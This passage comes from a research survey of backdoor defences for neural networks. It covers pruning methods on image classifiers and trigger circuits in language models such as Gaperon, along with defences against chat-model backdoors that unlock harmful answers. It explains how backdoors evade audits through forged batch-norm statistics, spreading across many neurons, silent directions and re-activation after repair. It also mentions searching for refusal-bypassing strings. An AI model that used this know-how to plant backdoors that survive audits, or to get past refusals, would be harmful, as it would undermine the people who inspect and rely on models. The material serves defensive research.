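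The batch-normalisation test has a more basic weakness, because an attacker who supplies the finished network also supplies its stored averages. Zheng and colleagues showed that an attacker can make these match clean data without changing any of the network's outputs, which defeats the test. Someone who plants a backdoor by editing weights, without training on triggered images, would not leave the trace that the test detects. Networks without batch normalisation, including most current language models, have no such averages to check.

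Attackers can also train a network to keep the two populations close together. One such attack still succeeded 24.65% of the time after the entropy test and 37.4% of the time after the batch-normalisation test.

### Sensitive neurons and silent neurons

The toy neurons from earlier sections show how these methods differ from a search for dormant neurons. Here, x is an ordinary feature between 0 and 1, and t is the brightness of the trigger pixel.

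| Neuron | Output on clean pictures | Length of weights |
|---|---|---|
| max(0, 2t − 1), fires only on the trigger | 0 | 2.00 |
| max(0, x + 2t), fires more strongly on the trigger | 0 to 1 | 2.24 |
| max(0, 2 − 2x − 2t), suppressed by the trigger | 0 to 2 | 2.83 |
| max(0, x), harmless | 0 to 1 | 1.00 |
| max(0, 2 − 2x), harmless | 0 to 2 | 2.00 |

A defender who looks for silent neurons would find only the first. Adversarial Neuron Pruning cannot distinguish the second from max(0, x), although the second has a weight vector more than twice as long. The stored averages could also expose all three backdoor neurons. If 10% of the training pictures had a fully lit pixel, the mean total would rise by 0.2 for the first two neurons and fall by 0.2 for the third.

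A defender who finds an active backdoor neuron can't always delete it safely, since pruning the second or third neuron would ruin the toy network. The last neuron is harmless but has the same score as the first, so a score is informative only when compared with the others in its layer.

Even that comparison depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. A neuron that computes max(0, 2t − 1) with an outgoing weight of −5 has the same effect as one that computes max(0, 4t − 2) with an outgoing weight of −2.5, but their scores are 2 and 4. Because the method ignores outgoing weights, it can flag a neuron that has little influence on the answer and miss one that has a large influence.

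A trigger that changes much of the picture may not need a sensitive neuron. To move a neuron's total by 2, a trigger that changes the picture by a distance of 0.5 needs a neuron with a Lipschitz constant of at least 4, while a trigger that changes it by 10 needs a constant of only 0.2. Still, Lipschitz pruning worked well in the original tests against Blend, which alters the whole picture.

The method uses only weights, so it can examine a neuron that no available input activates, as can later weight audits of language models. But it cannot determine whether the neuron could ever fire, because the neuron's score does not depend on its bias. For a pixel brightness t between 0 and 1, the neurons max(0, 2t − 1) and max(0, 2t − 10) both score 2, although the first fires when the pixel is fully lit and the second never fires.

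## Twelve backdoors tested against pruning in 2025

Researchers usually test pruning because they are proposing a rival defence, but Xu, Liu and colleagues started from the attacker's side. Their 2025 paper, *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, tests twelve published backdoors against 17 defences, four of which prune neurons. In one of these tests, a BadNets trigger still worked 72% of the time after fine-pruning.

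The main experiments trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, with the trigger in 5% of the training images by default. The four pruning defences were fine-pruning, Adversarial Neuron Pruning, channel Lipschitz pruning and Reconstructive Neuron Pruning. The last of these makes the network unlearn ordinary images, then learns a mask for each neuron to restore the network's accuracy. Backdoor neurons contribute little to the ordinary task, so their masks should fall towards zero. Fine-pruning used 2,500 clean images, Lipschitz pruning used none, and the other two used 500 each.

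Four of the backdoors (BadNets, Blend, the input-aware attack and the clean-label attack) also appeared in the 2021 comparison. WaNet warps the picture slightly, and Bpp coarsens the colours. AdvDoor and Narcissus use faint patterns optimised to resemble the target class. Adap-blend and SSDT are designed to make the network's internal responses to clean and triggered images harder to tell apart, while DFST discourages the network from relying on simple features of the trigger. DFBA edits the weights directly, without any poisoned training, and its backdoor runs through a single neuron in each layer before the output.

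The first five columns of figures show attack success rates. The last two show clean accuracy before and after fine-pruning. All figures are percentages.

| Backdoor | No defence | Fine-pruning | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Lipschitz pruning | Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 71.71 | 1.06 | 49.02 | 13.82 | 93.13 | 92.42 |
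| Blend | 100 | 99.99 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 57.98 | 94.42 | 93.08 |
| WaNet | 99.37 | 4.60 | 0.49 | 2.12 | 3.17 | 93.60 | 92.96 |
| Input-aware | 97.10 | 1.22 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 92.88 | 91.96 |
| AdvDoor | 100 | 98.69 | 28.83 | 6.13 | 44.60 | 93.97 | 93.37 |
| Bpp | 99.93 | 18.89 | 2.97 | 1.89 | 5.79 | 94.19 | 93.38 |
| Clean-label | 100 | 93.57 | 24.43 | 0.38 | 33.60 | 94.31 | 92.22 |
| Narcissus | 99.64 | 96.54 | 49.18 | 97.82 | 94.59 | 93.58 | 93.49 |
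| Adap-blend | 99.67 | 95.50 | 67.73 | 99.62 | 1.56 | 92.74 | 92.06 |
| SSDT | 90.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 3.30 | 93.70 | 93.41 |
| DFST | 100 | 93.84 | 3.72 | 3.53 | 12.68 | 95.23 | 94.79 |
| DFBA | 100 | 0.03 | 9.55 | 9.57 | 0.90 | 88.99 | 86.85 |

After fine-pruning, seven of the twelve backdoors still worked more than 60% of the time, and six of those more than 90%. The other five worked less than 20% of the time, so the average of 56% describes none of the networks well.

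DFBA best fits the original idea behind fine-pruning. Its path of single neurons has no role in classifying ordinary pictures, so if those neurons are quiet on clean data, a defender who prunes the quietest neurons first should soon reach them.

Xu and colleagues count a defence as successful if it brings the attack success rate below 60%, which is a generous threshold. With a threshold of 20%, fine-pruning succeeds against five backdoors, Adversarial Neuron Pruning and Reconstructive Neuron Pruning against eight each, and Lipschitz pruning against nine. Fine-pruning also lost the least clean accuracy, 0.9 points on average compared with 1.9 to 3.8 for the others. Some of the better results came with large losses in clean accuracy. For example, Reconstructive Neuron Pruning nearly eliminated Adap-blend but reduced clean accuracy by 14 points.

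For every backdoor except Narcissus, at least one of the four methods brought the attack success rate below 7%. But the best method varies by backdoor, and a defender who can't measure attack success doesn't know which method has worked.

The results also depend on the dataset and architecture. Xu and colleagues repeated part of the comparison on 200 classes of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, with a more recent convolutional network. After Lipschitz pruning, six of the eight published backdoors they tested still worked more than 60% of the time, compared with only one of the same eight on CIFAR-10. WaNet's success rate after pruning was 2.12% on CIFAR-10 and 99.78% on ImageNet.

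### Prominent neurons that need not be quiet

In the backdoored networks, Xu and colleagues found a small set of neurons closely tied to the trigger. They measured the trigger-activated change of 512 neurons in the layer before the classifier's output. A few neurons in these networks had far higher values than the rest, and far higher than any in a clean network.

They then deleted the neurons with the highest values, which a defender without the trigger could not do. For each of the ten published backdoors in this test, they found a cut-off that disabled the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high. This is stronger evidence than the plots alone because it shows that the backdoors depended on neurons that could be removed with little loss of clean accuracy.

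These results support the idea that a backdoor sits in a few neurons more than the idea that those neurons are silent on clean inputs. If the prominent neurons had also been the quietest, fine-pruning should have removed them. This is an inference from the two sets of results, because the paper does not report how active those neurons were on clean images. However, in 2020 Veldanda and Garg directly observed a network whose backdoor neurons also fired on clean faces.

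A small variation on the trigger-pixel network shows how a neuron can be prominent, active and still expendable. The inputs x and t and the two classes are the same as before, but there are two hidden neurons:

A = max(0, x),  B = max(0, x + 20t),  score = 1 − 1.8A − 0.2B.

On clean pictures, t is 0, both neurons output x, and the score is 1 − 2x, the same as in the harmless network. When the pixel is fully lit, the score is −3 − 2x, so the network puts every picture in class B. Suppose x takes every value between 0 and 1 equally often.

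| Neuron | Average clean output | Change when the pixel lights up | Effect of deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | Half of clean pictures get the wrong class |
| B | 0.5 | 20 | About 6% get the wrong class, and the backdoor stops working |

Ranking neurons by clean activity puts A and B level, so the defender has no reason to delete B first. Ranking them by trigger-activated change puts B first. Deleting B reduces clean accuracy only slightly because the network relies mostly on A for clean inputs, and fine-tuning could recover the lost accuracy by changing A's weight from −1.8 to −2.

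Xu and colleagues also built a backdoor that is less prominent because it spreads across many neurons instead of a few. It largely survived all four pruning defences.

### BadNets at 5% and at 72%

In 2021, Wu and Wang also fine-pruned a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor. They too used CIFAR-10, a three-by-three-pixel trigger, a 5% poisoning rate and 200 passes through the training data. The backdoor's success rate fell to 5.34%. The differences between the papers matter because an auditor who read only one would get the wrong idea of what fine-pruning can do.

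| | Wu and Wang | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images for fine-pruning | 500 | 2,500 |
| Had the network trained on those images? | No | Probably |
| Clean accuracy before and after (%) | 93.73 and 92.18 | 93.13 and 92.42 |
| Attack success rate after (%) | 5.34, averaged over five runs | 71.71 |

The number of clean images does not explain the difference between the 2021 and 2025 results. Wu and Wang found that fine-pruning left BadNets at 30.71% with 50 images, 5.34% with 500 and 1.83% with 5,000, so 2,500 images should have left it at a few per cent. The results for the Blend backdoor conflict in the same way, as it fell to 0.38% with 5,000 images in 2021 but stayed at 99.99% with 2,500 in 2025.

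Chance is also an unlikely explanation for BadNets. Across the five runs with 500 images, the standard deviation was about 2 points. (For Blend it was nearly 15, so a single result for that backdoor is much less reliable.)

The researchers stopped pruning at different points. Wu and Wang pruned the last convolutional layer until accuracy dropped noticeably. Xu and colleagues ran the BackdoorBench code with its default settings. In the benchmark's first version, the default allows clean accuracy to fall by 10% of its original value, to about 84% for this network, before fine-tuning begins (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022, supplementary material). If the 2025 experiment used the same default, the defender was not especially cautious about deleting neurons.

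According to its documentation, BackdoorBench's fine-pruning module, *defense.fp*, ends by saving the version of the network with the largest gap between clean accuracy and attack success rate. A real defender could not make that choice, because it requires triggered images. If the 2025 run included this step, 71.71% is a favourable figure for fine-pruning.

A more promising explanation is that the fine-tuning stage hardly changed the 2025 network. A network that already fits the fine-tuning images receives almost no gradient from them. *BackdoorBench* reports that as the poisoning rate grows, attack success after fine-tuning or fine-pruning first rises and then falls sharply. To find out why, it examines the fine-tuning of networks with a clean-label backdoor at two poisoning rates. At 5%, the network classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly before the repair, and fine-tuning barely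 changed its response to triggered images. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed that response much more.

That comparison may exaggerate the role of the poisoning rate. Each CIFAR-10 class makes up 10% of the training images, and a clean-label attack poisons only the target class. At a rate of 10%, every training image of the target class therefore contained the trigger, and this alone could account for the drop from 99% to 92%.

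But the mechanism should apply to any network that has memorised its fine-tuning images. Wu and Wang trained on 90% of the dataset and took their clean images from the other 10%, so their network had never seen those images and would have misclassified perhaps one in sixteen. Xu and colleagues describe their clean images as a share of the training data, so their network had probably already learned them, leaving fine-tuning little to correct.

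The results for fine-tuning without pruning fit this explanation. With 500 images, Wu and Wang reduced BadNets to 11.70% at one learning rate and 2.95% at twice that rate. In the 2025 test, fine-tuning with the same number of images left it at 43.96%. Fine-pruning did even worse, although it had five times as much data. The gap was much larger for DFST, which fell to 2.07% after fine-tuning but only to 93.84% after fine-pruning. Deleting quiet neurons first should not protect a backdoor, so the two defences probably differed in how much their training stages changed the weights.

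Memorised images cannot be the whole explanation, because Lipschitz pruning uses no images. It reduced the success rate of a BadNets backdoor to 1.38% in the 2022 test by Zheng and colleagues, but only to 49.02% in 2025, with a larger loss of clean accuracy. The 2025 network was therefore probably harder to repair. Networks with the same kind of trigger can differ a great deal. In Wu, Chen and colleagues' own run at a 5% poisoning rate, the BadNets trigger worked 88.74% of the time before any defence, compared with 100% for Xu and colleagues. Veldanda and Garg had already shown that changing the training settings can be enough to defeat fine-pruning.

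It is unclear how much of the gap between 5% and 72% comes from the different networks and how much from the different versions of fine-pruning. Running both versions on both networks would help separate the two. Adversarial Neuron Pruning reduced the success rate of the 2025 BadNets backdoor to 1.06%, so the network did contain neurons whose deletion weakens the backdoor, and fine-pruning deleted the wrong neurons or too few of the right ones.

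The choice of cut-off matters for the newer methods too. Wu, Chen and colleagues varied the mask value below which Adversarial Neuron Pruning deletes a neuron, on a network with a three-by-three-pixel BadNets trigger. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.6 reduced the attack success rate from 8.09% to 0.07%, but also reduced clean accuracy from 86.93% to 70.27%. They chose not to tune each defence for each experiment, partly because a defender has no rule for choosing the best settings. Tuning would hide a method's sensitivity to its settings, which is one of its weaknesses. The 2026 results from Xu, Xu and Zhu also suggest that Adversarial Neuron Pruning is sensitive to its settings.

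### Filters with two jobs

Fine-pruning assumes that a defender can separate the neurons used for ordinary classification from those used for the backdoor. *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Jiang and Yi, 2024) measured how well this division holds in real networks. It treated each filter as one neuron because each filter produces one output channel.

They deleted each filter in turn and recorded two numbers:

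clean loss change = (loss on clean images without the filter) − (loss with it)

backdoor loss change = (loss on triggered images without the filter) − (loss with it)

The second number is calculated with the attacker's label as the correct answer, so a rise means that the backdoor has weakened. Filters fall into four types, depending on whether each number rises by more than a set threshold.

| | Clean loss rises | Clean loss barely changes |
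|---|---|---|
| **Backdoor loss rises** | Hybrid | Backdoor |
| **Backdoor loss barely changes** | Clean | Redundant |

Li and colleagues plotted both numbers for filters in early and late layers of ResNet-18 networks with six different backdoors, including BadNets, Blend and WaNet. Some filters contributed to both tasks.

These types are based on what happens when a filter is deleted, not directly on how active it is. If a filter outputs zero on every clean image in the sample, deleting it cannot change the clean loss on that sample, so it must be a backdoor filter or a redundant one. But a filter that is active on every clean image can also be a backdoor filter, if other filters supply the same information.

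Keeping a hybrid filter preserves part of the backdoor, but removing it lowers accuracy. The loss from removing one hybrid filter may be acceptable, especially if fine-tuning follows, but it grows if the backdoor is spread over many of them. The shared-neuron face network from 2018 is an extreme case, since pruning ruined its accuracy before weakening the backdoor. Changing some of a filter's weights instead of deleting it may work better. Chai and Chen took this approach in 2022.

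Deleting filters one at a time can also mislead a defender. If a network has two copies of the trigger-pixel neuron, each strong enough to flip the prediction for every picture, deleting either copy leaves the other in place. The backdoor loss hardly changes, so both look unimportant. The defender would have to delete them together to see their effect.

### Weights that are too large for the job

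Measuring the backdoor loss change requires the trigger, so Li and colleagues looked for a substitute that a defender can measure without it. Weight decay shrinks weights that contribute little, so in a clean network the length of a filter's weight vector should roughly track the filter's importance to accuracy. A filter that also serves a backdoor has extra weights, which make its vector longer than its importance to clean accuracy would predict. For example, if the weights for the ordinary task have a length of 3 and separate weights for the backdoor have a length of 4, the whole filter has a length of 5 but is only as important to clean accuracy as a filter of length 3.

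This relies on Li and colleagues' premise that each weight within a filter belongs to one task or the other. In real filters, some weights may serve both.

Their defence gives each filter a mask between 0 and 1 and minimises

(clean loss) + λ × (sum of each filter's mask × its length),

where λ sets how heavily the method penalises size. A large filter that contributes little to clean accuracy is the cheapest thing to shrink. A filter that is silent on all the clean images gets no support from the first term, so the penalty should shrink its mask as well. In this respect the method covers the neurons that fine-pruning was after, and it can also reach active neurons that are larger than they need to be.

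Li and colleagues found this step sufficient against BadNets and WaNet. DFST and some other advanced attacks left smaller backdoor filters, which the method could not easily distinguish from redundant ones. They therefore added a step that trains the network to do badly on clean images while weight decay continues. This shrinks the clean filters fastest, making the backdoor filters easier to identify. A third step identifies filters needed for clean accuracy and protects them from deletion, which matters most for hybrids. The method then removes backdoor filters and the hybrids that contribute most to the backdoor.

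The same idea can also test whether a network has a backdoor, which neither fine-pruning nor Lipschitz pruning does. The defender ranks filters by size and by clean loss change, and measures how well the two rankings agree before and after the network unlearns clean images. The agreement should weaken considerably in a backdoored network but hold in a clean one, because all of a clean network's filters shrink at similar rates.

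Li and colleagues report that their 2024 defence outperforms Reconstructive Neuron Pruning against more than ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, by Lin, Liu and colleagues, presents another 2024 defence that also uses how weights change when a network unlearns clean data. Unlike earlier defences, neither looks for quiet neurons.

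Some of the strongest results in the 2025 comparison came from a method that fine-tunes the network to correct unusually large weights, without deleting anything. It brought all twelve published backdoors below 24%. Xu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning methods generally do better because they can adjust every neuron, while pruning changes only a few.

### Whether a backdoor that stops responding has gone

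In all of these comparisons, a low attack success rate counts as a repair, but the rate can also be zero when a network gives triggered images a wrong label other than the attacker's target.

*BackdoorBench* therefore also reports robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the network assigns to their true class. The two shares add up to at most 100%, and the shortfall consists of triggered images that get a wrong label other than the attacker's. Across its tests, the shortfall grew with the number of classes, from CIFAR-10 with ten to Tiny ImageNet with 200. Part of this increase comes from the difficulty of the task, since a network that often misclassifies clean images will misclassify triggered ones too.

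A network that handles triggered images correctly may still contain much of the backdoor. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) proposed the backdoor existence coefficient to measure how much remains. It compares the repaired network with the original backdoored one and with a clean one.

The calculation has three steps:

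1. In each layer of the backdoored network, find the neurons with a high trigger-activated change.
2. Run triggered images through all three networks and record the outputs of the neurons in those positions. Then calculate how similar the repaired network's outputs are to the backdoored network's, and do the same for the clean network. The similarity measure, centred kernel alignment, compares which images each network treats as alike.
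3. Rescale the similarity in each layer so that the clean network scores 0 and the backdoored network scores 1, and average over the layers.

If R is the repaired network's similarity to the backdoored one, and C is the clean network's, the rescaled value for a layer is

(R − C) / (1 − C).

The 1 is the backdoored network's similarity to itself. For example, if R = 0.86 and C = 0.30, the value is 0.56/0.70 = 0.8. Subtracting C matters because two networks that classify the same pictures respond to them in partly similar ways, whether or not either has a backdoor.

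Zhu and colleagues plotted the coefficient against the attack success rate for combinations of three attacks and three defences. The attack success rate had fallen almost to zero, about the level of a clean network, but the coefficient remained high. They concluded that the defences had left the backdoors dormant instead of removing them. "Dormant" here describes the whole backdoor after a repair, not neurons that are silent on clean inputs. The backdoor's neurons may respond strongly to the trigger without affecting the network's answer.

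The trigger-pixel network shows how that can happen. If a repair changes the backdoor neuron's outgoing weight from −5 to 0 but leaves its incoming weight and bias alone, the neuron detects the trigger exactly as before. Its outputs are the same as in the backdoored network, so by this measure the backdoor is fully present, even though the trigger no longer works on any picture. A high coefficient is therefore evidence that the network still recognises the trigger, but not necessarily that the attacker could still use it.

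The similarity measure also ignores overall scale. A repair that reduced all the backdoor neurons' outputs to a tenth of their size might make them harmless without lowering the coefficient. A deleted neuron, however, outputs the same value for every image, so it has no pattern left to compare. The coefficient should therefore be low after pruning that removes the right neurons and high after pruning that misses them.

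Zhu and colleagues also showed that an attacker could revive such backdoors by slightly altering the trigger, without further access to the weights. Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can also fool a classifier that has no backdoor, so revival is good evidence of a surviving backdoor only to the extent that it is easier than fooling a clean classifier.

Calculating the coefficient requires the trigger, the original backdoored network and a clean network trained for the same task. An auditor normally has only the suspect network, and an auditor who also had the clean network could use it instead.

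## A language-switching trigger in the Gaperon models, 2026

All twelve backdoors in the 2025 comparison were in image classifiers. In a language model, a backdoor can change a whole passage instead of a single label, and its trigger can be a few ordinary-looking words. Gaperon, a family of French and English language models from 2025, is convenient for studying such backdoors because its developers put two harmless triggers into the training text from the start. Each trigger is a sequence of three Latin words. One makes the model continue an English text in French, and the other makes it continue in German. The models come in three sizes, with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights (1B, 8B and 24B).

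### Swapping activity between two runs

A transformer splits text into tokens and predicts the next one. At each token's position, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which has 4,096 numbers in the 8B model. Each of that model's 32 layers adds to these numbers in two steps. First, 32 attention heads bring in information from earlier positions. Then a feed-forward layer, which contains the neurons, processes each position separately. The model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last position.

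Activation patching tests which components of a model affect its prediction. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, such as one with the trigger and one without, and copies one component's output from the first run into the second. If the second prediction moves towards the first, that component carries some of the difference between the inputs.

### Heads that serve both the trigger and the language

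Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, used patching to compare two sets of attention heads in all three models. To find the trigger heads, they took 1,000 English passages and added either the real trigger or one of ten fake ones, also Latin and with the same number of tokens. They replaced one head's output in a fake-trigger run with its average output over the real-trigger runs, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. To find the ordinary language heads, they left out the triggers and compared passages in the target language with the same passages in English.

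They then compared the ten strongest heads on each list using the Jaccard index:

J = (heads on both lists) / (different heads on the two lists combined).

If two lists of ten share five heads, they contain 15 different heads, so J is 5/15, or 0.33. Across the three models and two languages, J ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, meaning that the lists shared three to six heads out of ten.

Two random lists of ten from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share 0.1 heads on average, and Lasnier and colleagues put the probability of sharing five at less than one in a million. They assumed that every head was equally likely to be listed, but the trigger heads in the 8B model were mostly in the upper third of the network. Even if only heads in that third could be listed, two random lists would share about 0.3 heads on average, so the overlap is far more than chance would produce.

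The model also relied on many of these shared heads for passages in Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger. The trigger therefore seems to use machinery the model already had for choosing an output language.

Removing the shared heads made the model worse at predicting German continuations, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. It had almost no effect on French in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models were trained on so much French that they have other ways to produce it. Patching shows that the shared heads can promote French, but the larger models don't seem to depend on them.

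### Following nine tokens through the 8B model

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger in the 8B model in more detail. Its three words make up nine tokens. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time in its original order and at least 96% of the time in four of the five other word orders, but only 69.8% of the time with the words reversed. With the tokens scrambled across word boundaries, the model preferred French on only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact trigger.

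They measured the model's preference as the average score of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones. After the trigger, the median difference was +5.5. When they replaced the trigger's tokens with random noise, it was about −0.9. They then restored one component at a time and calculated

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (triggered − corrupted).

For example, a component that raised the difference from −0.9 to 2.3 would have a recovery of 3.2/6.4, or 50%.

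Layers 3 to 7, counting from 0, gather the trigger's tokens into the residual stream at the last position. Many attention heads contribute to this. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20–25%. The final feed-forward layer then turns the signal into a preference for French, with a recovery of about 62%.

In between, the signal passes through more than 20 layers. When Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the residual stream at the last position in any layer they tested, the trigger almost completely stopped working, so the signal must pass through that position. But this test replaces all 4,096 numbers there, including everything the model needs for ordinary text, so it doesn't identify which of them carry the signal.

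The choice of corruption also affected the results. Random noise made the model produce repeated characters or fragments of code in six of ten test cases, so the researchers repeated the main measurements using common English words. The two sets of results agreed to within about 3 points for the later layers, but at layer 3 recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with words, which makes it harder to tell exactly where the model assembles the trigger.

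The two Gaperon studies partly disagree about French in the 8B model. Lasnier and colleagues found strong shared heads in layers 27 and 30. Kulumba and colleagues found no consistent positive contribution from any component between layers 8 and 30, apart from an unstable one in layer 17. The studies used different corrupted inputs and different measures of success, which may explain the disagreement. Kulumba and colleagues' result also fits the earlier finding that removing the shared heads hardly affected French.

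### Why a language probe still reads English

Kulumba and colleagues also trained a linear probe for each layer, which converts a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream into a probability that the text is French. The probes detected ordinary French at every layer. After the trigger, however, the probability was close to zero from about layer 17 to layer 26, and close to one only at the last layer.

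Kulumba and colleagues concluded that the trigger's signal travels in a subspace at right angles to the direction that separates French from English. A probe with weights p responds to a signal s only through p·s. If p is (1, 0) and s is (0, 5), the product is zero, and the probe's output does not change however strong the signal is. The text before the trigger is in English, so a probe that misses the signal would still be expected to output "English". The model may also represent that a text is in French differently from how it represents that the next word should be in French.

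The evidence for a separate subspace is weaker than the evidence that the signal is present. Kulumba and colleagues trained the probes on 30 pairs of sentences. With standard training methods, a probe's weights are a combination of its training examples, so these probes would miss any signal at right angles to the activations for all 60 sentences, which leaves at least 4,036 of the 4,096 dimensions uncovered. A probe could detect only about 1.5% of the squared length of a signal in a random direction, so it could easily miss the signal even if there were no separate subspace. Kulumba and colleagues also found that different sentence pairs agreed on a French–English direction only in layers 0 to 5, so, as they acknowledge, the middle layers have no stable direction for the signal to be at right angles to.

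### A silent direction in active neurons

A signal that runs along a direction, rather than through a single unit, need not involve any dormant neurons. A small variation on the trigger-pixel network demonstrates this. As before, x is the ordinary feature, t is the brightness of the corner pixel, and a negative score means class B. The network has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, 1 + x + t),  h₂ = max(0, 1 + x − t),  score = 3 − 3h₁ + h₂.

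| x | t | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 2 | −3.4 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 2 | −4.6 |

Both neurons fire on every clean picture, with outputs between 1 and 2, so a search for dormant neurons would find nothing. The difference between their outputs is zero on every clean picture and becomes 2 when the pixel lights up. This difference is a silent direction, and the backdoor works entirely through it.

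Pruning does not help either, much as in the shared-neuron networks of 2018. If h₁ is pruned, the network puts every clean picture in class A, and if h₂ is pruned, it puts almost every one in class B. But changing the two outgoing weights from −3 and 1 to −1 and −1 removes the backdoor. The score becomes 3 − (h₁ + h₂), which equals 1 − 2x whether or not the pixel is lit.

The argument from zero applies to this direction as it does to a dormant neuron. Because h₁ and h₂ are equal on every clean picture, their outgoing weights receive equal gradients, so both weights change by the same amount and stay 4 apart. This protection may not last, because if the network makes errors on clean pictures, fine-tuning also pushes the two neurons' incoming weights in opposite directions, and h₁ and h₂ start to differ on clean inputs.

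Neither Gaperon study measured how active individual neurons were on clean text, so the trigger may or may not rely on neurons that stay silent there. In Microsoft Research's *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), researchers did put a backdoor in a language model's dormant neurons by rewriting them by hand.

An auditor could look for silent directions instead of silent neurons by calculating which combinations of activity never vary on clean text, but a small sample leaves far too many candidates. With sixty inputs to a layer with 4,096 outputs, at least 4,036 dimensions show no activity, even in an honestly trained model.

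Guessing a useful direction from general principles has also worked poorly. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 language models by adding a direction to their internal activity. A direction based on six general questions, taken from earlier work on detecting backdoored models, did no better than random directions. One built from the trigger did better, but an auditor would not have the trigger.

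### Pruning "backdoor critical neurons"

Other researchers have nevertheless weakened language-model backdoors by changing a few neurons. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) worked with chat models whose backdoors make them answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. (This is a different Li from the 2024 study of filters with two functions.) Of the four attacks they studied, two planted the backdoor by fine-tuning and two by editing the weights directly.

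The defence, called DeCNIP, first searches for short strings that have the same effect as the trigger. It then compares each neuron's average activity on ordinary prompts, including harmful ones without a trigger, with its activity on harmful prompts that contain one of these strings. A neuron counts as critical if it passes either of two tests:

- Its average is above zero in both cases and rises by more than a set amount and a set percentage. For Llama-2, a chat model from Meta, these were 1 and 25%.
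- Its average changes sign, and the change exceeds the set amount.

A neuron that averages 4 on ordinary prompts and 6 with the trigger would pass the first test, although it is never dormant. A neuron that averages exactly zero on ordinary prompts would fail both tests, no matter how strongly it responded to the trigger.

These models use gated feed-forward layers like SwiGLU, in which each neuron multiplies a gate value by a second number. DeCNIP examines each neuron's parts separately and applies only the first test to the gate. The closest equivalent to a dormant ReLU neuron that the trigger activates is a gate whose average value is negative on ordinary prompts and large and positive with the trigger. Such a gate would not pass that test, though DeCNIP might still detect the neuron through its other parts.

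DeCNIP reduces the weights of the selected neurons, on average about 0.1% of all neurons, instead of deleting them. Across five models and four attacks, the mean attack success rate fell from 65.18% to 2.90% for the strings found by the search and 2.52% for the original triggers. The more detailed results for the found strings average about 3.4% rather than 2.90%. A general pruning method designed to make models smaller left the rate at 29.86%. DeCNIP also kept about 97% of the models' performance on ordinary tasks.

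When Li and colleagues reduced the selected weights almost to zero, performance in coding and conversation collapsed. Reducing them to a tenth of their original values avoided this and still suppressed the backdoors. The neurons therefore seem to have contributed to ordinary tasks too, which is further evidence that they were not dormant on clean inputs.

The researchers kept only strings that worked at least 90% as well as the original trigger, a comparison a real defender could not make. Their search also adapts a known technique for finding strings that defeat the safety training of ordinary models, and most of the strings it found looked nothing like the original triggers. Some of the "backdoor critical" neurons may therefore be part of a general mechanism for bypassing the model's refusals. The backdoor probably uses that mechanism too, since weakening the neurons also disabled the original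 triggers.

### Removing one backdoor by removing another

Two studies from June 2026 tested more directly whether different backdoors share mechanisms. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six models with up to eight backdoors each. Some triggers switched the language to French or German. Others made the text positive or negative, changed it to upper or lower case, or produced a fixed sentence. The researchers removed one backdoor at a time by training on texts that contained its trigger but continued normally.

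In an 8B Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing one of the fixed-sentence backdoors hardly affected it. Training on the same kind of text without any trigger left all the backdoors working, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the result.

To investigate the cause, Bouger and colleagues measured how much removing a backdoor changed the activity of each attention head and feed-forward layer. They calculated the distance between two removals by adding up the differences between these changes for each component. If two components changed by 0.4 and 0.1 in one removal and by 0.3 and 0.3 in another, the distance would be 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Smaller distances were associated with greater suppression of the second backdoor, with a mean rank correlation of 0.93 in the 8B Llama model. The measure ignores the direction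 of each change, so two removals could push a component in opposite directions and still look alike.

Bouger and colleagues point out that all eight triggers also consisted of three uncommon words. The model may partly have learned to ignore any odd three-word sequence. That can't be the whole explanation, because the fixed-sentence backdoors had the same kind of trigger and usually survived.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* used more varied triggers: an inserted string, a writing style and a sentence structure. All of them made the model answer harmful requests. The average changes they caused in the middle and later layers pointed in similar directions. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same kind and 0.6 to 0.8 for different kinds. Some of this similarity may reflect similar answers, since late layers prepare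 the output.

The defence plants a backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the model to refuse when that trigger appears. In an 8B Llama model, this reduced the success rate of an unknown inserted-string backdoor from 83.84% to 1.01%, while training on refusals without the planted backdoor reduced it only to 57.58%. The defence does not require finding any neurons, but it worked much less well when the planted and unknown backdoors had different goals, so a defender needs some idea of what the attacker wanted.

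### Different training or different measurements?

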